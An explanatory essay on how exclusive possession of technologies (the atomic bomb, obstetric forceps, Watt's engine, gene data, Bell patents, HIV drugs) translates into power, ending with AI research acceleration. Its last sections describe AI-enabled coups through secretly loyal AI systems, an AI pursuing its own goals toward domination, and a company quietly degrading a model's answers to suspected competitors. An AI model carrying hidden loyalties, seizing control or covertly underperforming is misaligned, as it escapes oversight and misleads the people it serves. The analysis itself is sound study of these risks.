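Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear weapons help a state coerce its rivals. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), found that nuclear states are no better than others at using threats to make a rival change course, because few rivals believe they would use the bomb for that purpose. The Berlin blockade fits that finding fairly well. Matthew Kroenig found in a 2013 article that the side with more warheads tends to win nuclear crises, but he studied only crises between two nuclear-armed states, so his evidence doesn't cover the years of monopoly. He might also reply that fifty unassembled bombs gave the United States little superiority.

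Paul Avey argues in *Tempting Fate* (2019) that countries without nuclear weapons challenge countries that have them when they expect the dispute to stay too small for nuclear use to be worthwhile. Stalin, for example, could lift the Berlin blockade at any time, and he left the Western powers to decide whether to fire the first shot.

Moscow took the American bomb seriously, however. Gordin suggests that the Soviets kept quiet about their own first test because they feared an attack before they had built a stockpile. The monopoly seems to have made Stalin more careful without making him give anything up.

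### How wrong the forecasts were

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, heads of wartime research | September 1944 | Others could catch up by about 1948 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves, if the Soviets worked in full secrecy | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, probably the latter |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
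| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948, repeated August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Most of these forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb come from Gordin, and the CIA's comes from Steury. Truman thought the Soviets would "never" build one, according to War on the Rocks. Bush and Conant made their forecast before anyone had tested a bomb, and they were off by only about a year.

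After the Soviet test, the CIA's director said the agency had been off by a "few months". That was true only of the earliest date it had considered possible for a Soviet bomb. The date it had considered most probable was off by almost four years. The CIA's estimates had become more precise but less accurate as analysts worked on them.

People with more secret information tended to expect the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust he had helped to set up controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that a ruined Soviet economy could overcome the shortage. He was right that uranium was the main obstacle, but he did not expect Stalin to sacrifice the civilian economy to get past it. Uranium was also more common than most people thought, and the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946.

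The CIA had evidence that should have made it doubt that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. In 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the works was making 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers showed the calcium going to a Soviet uranium plant, and analysts calculated that it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. That was far more than they believed Soviet reserves could support, but they trusted the prewar geological surveys and decided that the Soviet programme was going badly.

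The United States discovered the Soviet test by sampling the air, which proved a better method than estimating. On 3 September 1949, a US weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected samples for the Air Force that led to the discovery, according to the National Security Archive. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

### What the spies contributed

The forecasts left out espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, both passed details of the plutonium bomb to Moscow from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. Lobner writes in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test* that the first Soviet device may have closely resembled the Nagasaki bomb. In December 1946 a US Army codebreaker decrypted a wartime Soviet cable listing scientists at Los Alamos, but the Army kept this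 extremely secret. In July 1950, four months after a British court convicted Fuchs, the CIA was still reporting that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

Historians commonly say that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building the bomb, though the true figure may be at the lower end. Soviet scientists had begun work on the physics in the middle of the war, and the stolen design did not provide any plutonium. It did give them confidence, because the design had already worked, and it helped them avoid some mistakes while the plants were under construction. The Americans themselves had revealed the most valuable fact, that a bomb was possible, when they bombed Hiroshima.

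### What depended on uranium, and what did not

Atomic bombs needed scarce fissile material, which limited the American arsenal to 13 bombs after two and a half years, let Washington try to corner the supply, and made it possible to imagine a UN agency controlling the weapon by owning the mines. Software needs no scarce material, so its holder or a thief can copy it at almost no cost. AI falls somewhere in between, because a stolen model still needs a lot of computing power to run at scale.

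Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development, entry is cheaper, and outsiders would find it harder to check what developers are doing. A state also gains little from extra nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas the value of better AI has no obvious limit. If that is right, a monopoly on AI could matter more than the American nuclear monopoly did.

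Similar forecasting errors could occur with other technologies. American analysts judged a rival by their own experience and by the obstacle they understood best, and secrecy divided the relevant facts among different people. Gordin sees the same risk in today's forecasts about AI, with corporate secrets in place of military ones. He also notes that people who said "five years" often meant different things, such as a working reactor, a first test or a usable arsenal. A company that says it is a year ahead may be just as vague.

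Britain's reaction did not depend on uranium either, and a partner that loses access to any important technology has a reason to build its own. The dispute over who should disclose first could also recur wherever a holder asks rivals to open up while it keeps its lead. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post written with AI in mind, suggests that one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Its example is the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. But three countries already had the bomb by then, so the agency's record is little evidence of whether partial measures could have worked while only one did.

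## What happened when firms and professions kept inventions to themselves?

Private holders have kept inventions to themselves for much longer than the four years of the American atomic monopoly. One English family kept a medical instrument secret for about a century.

### The Chamberlens' forceps

Obstetric forceps are two curved blades that grip a baby's head so that an attendant can pull the baby out when labour stalls. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and physicians in London, probably had them by 1630 and kept them secret. In 1733 the surgeon Edmund Chapman published what he could discover of their method. Older accounts disagree about how long the secret lasted. White's 1878 lecture, *The Obstetrical Forceps*, gives roughly a century, while Greene, in *Forceps Delivery*, told doctors in 1889 that it had lasted fifty years and that the profession learned of it in about 1753.

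The best physical evidence turned up long afterwards, when an occupant of the Chamberlen family's former house in Essex found a trapdoor in an old closet. According to Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, it led to a hiding place with family letters and two bags of instruments, including several forceps. There was also a petition to the House of Commons lamenting the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinting that Chamberlen would disclose his method if Parliament paid him. The stories that the family carried the forceps in a gilded box and blindfolded the mothers are harder to check.

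Peter Chamberlen also planned to take over the licensing of midwives in London, and in 1634 sixty midwives petitioned Charles I against the plan. They warned that he had an interest in keeping them ignorant, because they would then have to call in his family. The bishop of London and the College of Physicians sided with the midwives.

Outsiders knew that the family claimed to have a special method. Peter's son Hugh went to Paris in 1670 to sell it. Phillips recounts in *Men-Midwives of the past* that Hugh tried to deliver a patient of François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician of the day, and killed her by rupturing her uterus. He went home without a sale, translated Mauriceau's textbook, built up a large practice and made a fortune. The method did not become public for about another sixty years. Rivals often start searching when they hear that something is possible, but the patient's death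 may have persuaded them that the family had no method worth finding.

Some children certainly died because of the secrecy. Phillips says that attendants commonly delivered a stuck baby with hooks fastened in its head, which killed it if it was still alive. But nobody can say how many the forceps would have saved, because obstructed labours went uncounted in seventeenth-century England and the Chamberlens left no record of how often their method worked. Wider use would also have meant that people less skilled than Hugh used the instrument.

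Doctors were slow to use forceps even after they had them. *The Forceps*, a note from 1869, attributes this to the influential obstetrician Thomas Denman, who taught that the baby's head should rest low in the pelvis for six hours before anyone intervened. By 1869 a Dublin hospital was using forceps in 232 of 6,053 births, about one in 26. The note attributes a steady fall in mothers' deaths there to earlier and more frequent use, but other aspects of hospital care may have changed at the same time.

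### The patent bargain

The Chamberlen petition asked for a lump sum in return for the secret. A patent instead gives the inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing a description of the invention. The state lets the inventor stop others from making, using or selling it for a fixed time, now usually 20 years from the application. The United States has required this exchange since 1790, according to *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022).

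A patent shortens the disclosure lag, but it can make the monopoly more secure. Independent discovery is one of the main ways a secret stops being exclusive, as happened to GCHQ's public-key methods. But a patent owner can stop even someone who made the same invention independently.

Some legal scholars doubt that the public gets much information in return for granting patents. According to Gross, they argue that patent lawyers disclose as little as they can, that inventors have reasons to avoid reading other people's patents, and that much of the content is available elsewhere. Patents may also delay follow-on innovation, meaning later work that builds on the invention. If the owner refuses permission or charges too much for it, improvements may have to wait until the patent expires.

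### Did Watt's patent hold back steam?

Early steam engines cooled their main cylinder at every stroke to condense the steam, then burned more coal to reheat it. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel. He patented this in 1769, and in 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800, so he and his partner, the industrialist Matthew Boulton, had 31 years of protection.

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine think Watt's steam engine patent did serious damage. In an extract in Mises Daily, they argue that Watt stayed ahead of his rivals by exploiting the legal system, and ask whether he delayed the industrial revolution by a decade or two. Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay* quotes their main evidence, which is that builders made few steam engines during the monopoly, and that so many innovations followed when it ended that competitors seem to have been holding them back.

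Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, accept that high-pressure steam, the next big advance, came only after 1800. They attribute the delay to causes other than Watt's patent, including a common belief that high-pressure engines were too dangerous. They suggest that the patent may have sped up the advance, because Richard Trevithick revived the supposedly obsolete idea of high pressure to avoid Watt's condenser.

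The two sides also disagree about how much Watt's patent covered. According to *Intellectual Steam* (Organizations and Markets, 2010), Boldrin and Levine think it was broad and blocked rival designs, whereas Selgin and Turner say the law of the time forbade patents on general ideas, so Watt owned only the condenser. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* (Bottomley, 2021) uses new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license the condenser. That makes a delay of decades harder to believe, although rivals who expected a lawsuit may have held back even if none came.

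The best evidence against the patent comes from Cornwall, where coal was expensive and mines used steam engines to pump out water. From 1811 Joel Lean, a mine manager, published regular reports comparing the engines at different mines, and engineers copied whatever worked. The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari has described this as collective invention. Sharing suited the investors who paid for the engines, because they often had stakes in several mines and gained when any of them burned less coal.

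The usual measure of a steam engine's efficiency is "duty", the work it does with a given amount of coal. Open Source Initiative's *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* reports that duty rose by 3.8% a year from 1772 to 1813 and by 8.5% a year from 1814 to 1852. The second figure must be a simple average, since 8.5% compounded over 38 years would have made engines 22 times as efficient. The first period includes 13 years after Watt's patent expired, so the acceleration fits the start of Lean's reports better than the end of the patent. FEE, a free-market group whose magazine published those figures, makes a more direct comparison, reporting that duty did not rise from 1786 to 1800, the last years of the patent.

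Watt's monopoly probably slowed improvements to his own type of engine. The claim that it delayed the whole industrial revolution rests on a guess about what his rivals would have done without it.

### Two years of exclusive gene data

The effect of exclusivity is easier to estimate when only some of thousands of similar things are exclusive. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams found such a case in the race to sequence the human genome, or work out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA.

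The Human Genome Project, a public effort, began in 1990 and from 1996 required its laboratories to post their data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, began competing with it in 1998 and published a draft genome in February 2001. Anyone could view Celera's data after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise it, and academics could use it in their papers. Companies had to negotiate a licence to sell anything based on it.

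Celera's hold on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and it was widely known that this would happen by 2003. Drug companies still paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access because, according to Craig Venter, who led Celera, they "didn't want to wait for it."

Williams compared the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced with 2,851 others that became public in 2001:

| By 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes | Shortfall after controls |
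| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 12 to 15% |
| Gene has at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% | 28 to 35% |
| Gene has a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17 to 21% |
| A diagnostic test uses the gene | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22 to 23% |

The last column gives Williams's estimates as a share of the average for all genes. The public project first targeted genes that scientists already suspected of causing disease, so Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. To account for this, Williams controlled for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001 and, in one version, for the gene's location in the genome.

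Williams also followed the same genes over time. Papers about a gene became more frequent in the first year after it left Celera's control and stayed more frequent. On this measure, Celera's control reduced the number of papers by about 45%, well above the estimate in the table. Her summary figure is a reduction of 20 to 30%, but the individual estimates vary a lot.

The loss was modest in absolute terms. Williams calculates from raw averages that there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests if Celera's genes had led to them at the same rate as the other genes. Applying her controlled estimates to Celera's 1,682 genes gives a smaller loss of roughly 440 to 550 papers and just over 20 tests.

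In theory, a company with a good idea for a test could have struck a deal with Celera that left both better off. Williams suggests that deals failed partly because a company had to reveal its idea to negotiate, and Celera, which was developing its own products, could have copied it. Celera also didn't know what its customers' research would cost, which may have made it hard to agree on a price. Some academics were put off too, although they had free access. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

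Williams gives two reasons why the result doesn't settle whether Celera's overall effect was harmful. Researchers may have worked on other genes instead, in which case the total loss was smaller. And the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 after Celera appeared, so the company may have slowed work on 6% of genes while speeding up access to all of them.

### Why gene patents looked harmless

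Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had no important effect on later research and commercial investment. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to data on both. Patented genes attracted more later work than unpatented ones, but they had already looked more valuable before they were patented.

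Sampat and Williams got round this by comparing genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners grant more patents than others, so two similar genes can end up with different legal status largely because of who examined the applications. Both methods suggested that, on average, the patents made little difference to later research. Ouellette (2015), in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*, recommended the examiner method to other researchers.

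The terms of access probably explain much of the difference from Celera. A patent publishes the gene sequence for anyone to read and discuss, and patent owners seldom sued academics. Celera's contract restricted the data itself, so researchers had to consider the terms before they started.

Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other American laboratories from testing those genes. This continued until 2013, when the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA.

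### Inventions that the US government sealed

During the Second World War, thousands of American inventors could neither disclose their inventions nor obtain patents on them. Under a law of July 1940, the patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret and could withhold the patent for as long as it thought necessary. Applicants could not appeal and faced up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention, but they could offer it to the government and might be paid later.

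Gross, an economist who studied the programme, puts the total at about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed. The orders covered radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, among other fields. The government lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy, and two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

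Gross compared firms' patenting before and after the war, based on the share of their wartime applications that the patent office had sealed. Firms with a higher share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field. The effect was strongest among small firms and those without a government research contract, since a firm that could sell its secret invention to the military still had a customer. Gross can't be certain that firms invented less, because they may have kept their inventions out of the patent system. He thinks they probably did cut research, because if they had only switched to trade secrets, the effect should have been stronger among large firms.

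Secrecy also reduced commercial use, at least in the one company Gross could check. He searched Du Pont's product catalogues for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

The policy did keep secrets, however. New technical words from secret patents appeared in books and other patents no more often than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped. Secrecy orders are far rarer in peacetime, with 1,171 among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015. Gross notes that American officials have considered extending them to protect economic as well as military security.

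### When Bell had to open its patents

The Bell System was the dominant American telephone company, and its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 1934 investigators reported that the company owned or controlled 9,255 patents but was actively using only 4,225.

The US government sued Bell in 1949, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. Officials wanted to break the company up, but the Department of Defense lobbied against this because it considered Bell vital to national defence. The 1956 settlement left Bell intact, barred it from other industries and made it license all its existing patents without charge. This covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all those in force in the United States.

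*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) matched Bell's patents with similar ones from other owners and counted how often later patents cited each group. The two groups followed the same trend until 1956, when the Bell patents pulled ahead. The 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues put the rise in citations by other companies at 17% over five years, or about 1,000 citations. The rise was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% for large, old companies, which had presumably been able to negotiate licences all along.

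There was no gain in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so competitors could use the patents for free but had no way to sell telephones.

Other studies have found effects of a similar size when exclusive rights ended. Williams cites work on genetically engineered mice that DuPont controlled, which found that citations to related papers rose by 20 to 40% after the restrictions ended. Watzinger and colleagues cite a study that found a 50% rise in citations after courts struck down patents. That figure is probably too high for an ordinary patent, because people go to court over patents that block their work.

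### HIV drugs that most patients could not afford

The drugs that made HIV survivable were publicly known, and manufacturers outside the original companies could copy them. Doctors began treating patients with combinations of three drugs in 1996, and AIDS deaths in the United States fell by almost half the following year. The treatment cost roughly $10,000 to $15,000 per person per year. Most people with HIV lived in Africa, and hardly any of them or their governments could pay that.

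Indian law at the time allowed patents on ways of making a drug but not on the drug itself. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. Two months later, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa over a law that would have let it import cheaper medicines. Competition between generic manufacturers then brought the price of some combinations below $100.

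The drug companies' main defence was that firms fund research because they expect a monopoly on the results. That is a good argument for high prices in rich countries, but a much weaker one for the same prices in Africa, where the companies sold very little. They also feared that cheap pills would be resold in rich countries, or that patients there would demand the African price.

Price was only one of the obstacles. At the end of 2003, almost three years after Cipla's offer, about 400,000 of the roughly six million people in poorer countries who needed treatment were receiving it. Treatment also required clinics, tests and donors' money, and South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. The records are far better than those for the forceps, but it is still hard to say how many of the deaths between 1996 and 2001 were due to patents.

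### How long the effects lasted

Williams compared two groups of Celera's genes to test whether research catches up after a monopoly ends. The public project sequenced 1,047 of the genes in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the timing seems to have been unrelated to how promising a gene was. Scientists were soon publishing at the same rate about both groups. But the genes sequenced in 2003 were still less likely to have a known link to a trait or disease, and the gap remained when her data ended in 2009.

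Her results fit a simple account in which an extra year of exclusivity permanently delays knowledge about a gene by a year, and the delay does not grow over time. The evidence is limited, because the gap was statistically significant in only four of the years, two of them at the weaker 10% level.

Gross found that wartime inventions recovered better from secrecy. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive later citations than those from 1940, which had usually stayed secret for much longer. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and it later faded. Inventors had missed a round of improvements to the patents kept secret longer, but they had not forgotten those inventions.

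Firms that had left a field because of secrecy orders took longer to recover. In 1960, fifteen years after the government lifted the orders, they were still less likely to patent in that field. Moving people and equipment into a new field and back again costs money. Some firms may also have stayed away because they feared another order, since Congress extended the policy into peacetime in 1951, with orders that lasted a year unless the government renewed them.

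In Bell's case, the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports that the extra citations had disappeared by 1961, roughly when the patents would have expired. But patenting in the fields Bell had opened rose by 25% in the first five years compared with similar fields and kept growing, mostly because of small and new companies. In both cases, the longest-lasting effects came from firms entering or leaving a field, and missing papers or citations would not reveal those effects.

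Being first with a technology did not always leave the holder in a strong position. Celera stopped sequencing in 2001, most of its gene patent applications failed, and it eventually became a healthcare company. Bell kept control of the telephone business even after it had to give its patents away, because it owned the network.

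## How can early possession of a technology turn into power?

Neither Celera nor the United States gained much lasting power from being first. To gain more, a holder needs a way to turn its head start into wealth or control. It can trade on its advance knowledge, use the technology to extend its lead, use it as a weapon, or decide who else may have it.

### Trading on foreknowledge

Besides knowing how the invention works, an inventor has valuable early knowledge that some prices are about to change. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) uses the example of Eli Whitney, who in 1794 patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds. Whitney and his partners planned to do all the ginning themselves, but others copied the machine, and the partners spent years suing them with little success.

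Whitney could have made money without winning a lawsuit. Cheap ginning would change the price of cotton, of the land that could grow it and of the enslaved people forced to pick it. It would also affect warehouses, shipping firms, sites along new transport routes and the wool trade. Whitney knew this before anyone else, so he could have bought land before the public heard of the gin, though apparently he never did.

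Hirshleifer worked out how large such gains can be in an imaginary economy where corn is the only product. Everyone has 100 units today. Next year everyone will have 200 units if the harvest is good and 80 if it is poor, and they all think a good harvest has a 60% chance. People can trade promises of next year's corn. A promise of one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn if it is valid only after a good harvest, and 0.5 if it is valid only after a poor one. At those prices each person's wealth is 100 + (0.3 × 200) + (0.5 × 80) = 200 units.

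Suppose one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good:

- She trades everything she owns for good-harvest promises and gets 200 ÷ 0.3, or about 667 of them.
- She then tells everyone. The price of those promises rises to 0.5, so hers are worth about 333 units of today's corn.
- She sells half of them and ends up with 167 units today and 333 next year.

She has two-thirds more corn in both years than she would have had. Nobody grew more corn, so her gain came entirely from her neighbours. If everyone had heard the news at the same time, prices would have moved, nobody would have traded, and each person would still have had 100 units in the first year and 200 in the second.

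News is more useful when people can act on it. In an example from Hirshleifer, everyone can give up one unit today for one of two investments. One yields 25 units next year if the harvest is good, and the other yields 24 if it is poor. At the prices set before the news, the poor-harvest investment is worth 12 units and the good-harvest investment 7.5. Someone who secretly knows that the harvest will be good still chooses the poor-harvest investment, because she can sell the rights to its yield to people who don't know they will be worthless. People switch to the good-harvest investment only once the news is public.

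A speculator who learns of a technology early has a reason to make it public, since she profits when prices move. The Chamberlens lost their advantage if anyone learned about the forceps, but if Whitney had bought land to profit from the cotton gin, he would then have wanted the whole country to hear about it. Trading on foreknowledge can therefore shorten the delay before disclosure.

Whitney would have struggled to profit much by betting on cotton prices. Gains grow with the amount invested, so a person with little money makes little, while a bank or government with the same information could make a fortune. He might have sold the information to a richer investor, but the investor might not have believed him, since anyone can claim to know the future. He also couldn't be sure that cotton prices would fall, because many other events affected them.

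The possible profit has no fixed relation to an invention's usefulness. Hirshleifer imagines a minor change in locomotives that leads a railway's planners to choose a different route, which would raise some land values drastically and lower others. He therefore would not say whether inventors could do without patents, since some could make more than enough by trading and others would make almost nothing.

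### A lead that compounds

Some technologies speed up research, including research into their own successors. Suppose a breakthrough makes its holder's research m times as fast, and its rivals go without it for T months. In that time, the holder makes progress that would once have taken it m × T months, while the rivals make T months' worth, so the holder's lead grows by (m − 1) × T months.

Suppose a technology doubles its holder's rate of progress (m = 2). If rivals acquire it after 3 months, the holder has made 6 months of progress to their 3 and has gained 3 months on them. If they need 12 months, the holder has made 24 months of progress to their 12 and has gained a year.

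If a breakthrough doubles the speed of research and a rival gets it a year after the first holder, the holder is by then ahead by 12 months of progress at the old pace, assuming the two started level. The rival now also works at double speed, so it needs only 6 months to reach the point where the holder was when the rival got the breakthrough. The holder has moved on in the meantime and keeps a lead of 6 calendar months.

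Stix and colleagues worked through a similar case for AI. They assumed that algorithms improve threefold each year, so a company can get the same result a year later with a third of the computing. In their example, using an AI system for research raises the yearly improvement to ninefold. This doubles the speed of progress rather than tripling it, because two successive threefold improvements make a ninefold one. After one year, the company needs a third as much computing as a rival that started level with it but had no such system.

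The latest evidence on the value of m comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewing about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The blogger thezvi quotes their conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

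Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI use. On the central estimate, AI alone would then make research about 1.8 times as fast.

| Value of m | Origin of the figure | Lead gained in 3 months | Lead gained in 12 months |
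| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | METR's lowest estimate | 0.3 months | 1.2 months |
| 1.4 | METR, with other companies' models in the data | 1.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 1.8 | AI's share of METR's central estimate | 2.4 months | 9.6 months |
| 2 | METR's central estimate | 3 months | 12 months |
| 3 | Top of the range METR finds plausible | 6 months | 24 months |

The table probably overstates how fast Anthropic's lead over other AI companies is growing, because METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past, and its rivals are using AI for research too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's AI agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If a rival had reached 1.7 times its old pace while Anthropic reached 2, Anthropic would gain only (2 − 1.7) × 12, or 3.6 months, in a year.

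The estimate itself is also open to doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The company was preparing to go public at the time, so it stood to benefit from an impressive figure, although METR reached its conclusions independently.

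Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is a reasonable safety argument, but if the redactions do keep others from going faster, they also lengthen T for Anthropic.

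### Why m does not stay the same

The formula treats m as a constant, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why m is unlikely to be constant. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up in capability growth, so algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

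Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing for experiments grows as before, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to researchers must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that this boost is now about 10 times.

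The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who use the strongest internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

If Cotra is right about the easy ideas, a single breakthrough speeds up its holder's research only temporarily, and (m − 1) × T overstates the lead over a long period. The formula understates the lead if each new system is better at research than the last. If m is 2 for six months and 3 for the next six, the holder gains 18 months in a year, compared with 12 if m stays at 2.

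Cotra expects the second pattern unless something gets in the way, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

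### Force and the seizure of a state

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete domination of the world. He thought a project might get one by being first to build an AI far more capable than people. This would depend on how far ahead of the next project it was, compared with the time it needed to go from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.

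If that step took days and the next project was months behind, the leader would finish alone. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. If it took months or a few years, either could happen, because the gaps between states in past technology races were often about that long.

A holder with such an advantage may choose not to exploit it, as the United States did when it alone had the atomic bomb. Bostrom thought that human organisations hold back because they are unsure of winning, have trouble coordinating and value each extra bit of power less. He expected these reasons to apply less to an AI pursuing its own goals.

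In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how someone could seize control of a single country. Doing so today requires the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse. Advanced AI could do the work of those people.

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors for a coup. Leaders could build a workforce of AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Somebody could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and a government or an army could then adopt those systems. A few people could have exclusive access to capabilities that help with a coup, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers.

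Early access to AI matters most while it is exclusive. If several groups have equally good AI, a plotter who tries to break into the army's computers faces defences as good as the attack. If only one group has it, nobody else can match that group's planning or even work out what it is capable of. A lead of a few months could be enough to create this advantage if AI is improving fast. Loyalty also becomes a much bigger problem, because nobody else has a comparable system with which to resist.

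Stix and colleagues also explain why an AI company's growing power could go unseen. Outsiders have so far tracked a company's progress partly by how many chips it buys and how many data centres it builds. Those signs would be missing if AI systems made rapid progress by improving algorithms.

In one scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model. Their aims drift, and they use it to write persuasive material, find people's psychological weaknesses and run complicated schemes. Ordinary corporate abuse involves employees and leaves paper trails, but abuse carried out by an AI might do neither. Power could also build up without any plot, for example if a government came to rely on a company's AI for its military and strategic work until it could no longer do without the company.

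METR found that the speed-up at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training computing, so anyone counting chips could have missed it. According to The Indian Express, the systems behind it are unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR could see them because Anthropic gave it access. Research done by AI still uses a lot of computing, though. At OpenAI in October, the median researcher's use of AI agents would have cost an outside customer $2,400 a day. A company's electricity bill may show that it is running its chips hard, but not whether it is running them for customers or for itself.

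Nobody has carried out a coup like this, so the argument rests on what future systems could do. A plotter would still have to control buildings, weapons and people, and AI systems cannot yet replace a police force. The danger also depends on secrecy inside the company, which gets harder to maintain as more staff use the model.

### Choosing who else gets access

A holder can gain power without using the technology on anyone, by choosing who else can use it. If a company had a tool that doubles research speed and lent it to one of two equal firms for a year, that firm would gain the 12-month lead worked out above. The favoured firm would then depend on the company to keep the tool, and the other firm would have a reason to please the company.

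Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to withhold their best systems from the market, partly because competitors could use them to catch up. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski is more concerned about the effect on researchers than on competitors. He describes a "permissioned frontier", where a handful of companies decide who can work on the most advanced systems and what research those people may do.

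Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that let the company quietly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Users can complain about a refusal or go elsewhere, but they can do neither if they don't know the answers have got worse. Konwinski's deeper objection is that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He wants a well-funded public research commons to compete with the companies, and he accepts that misuse of advanced AI is a real danger.

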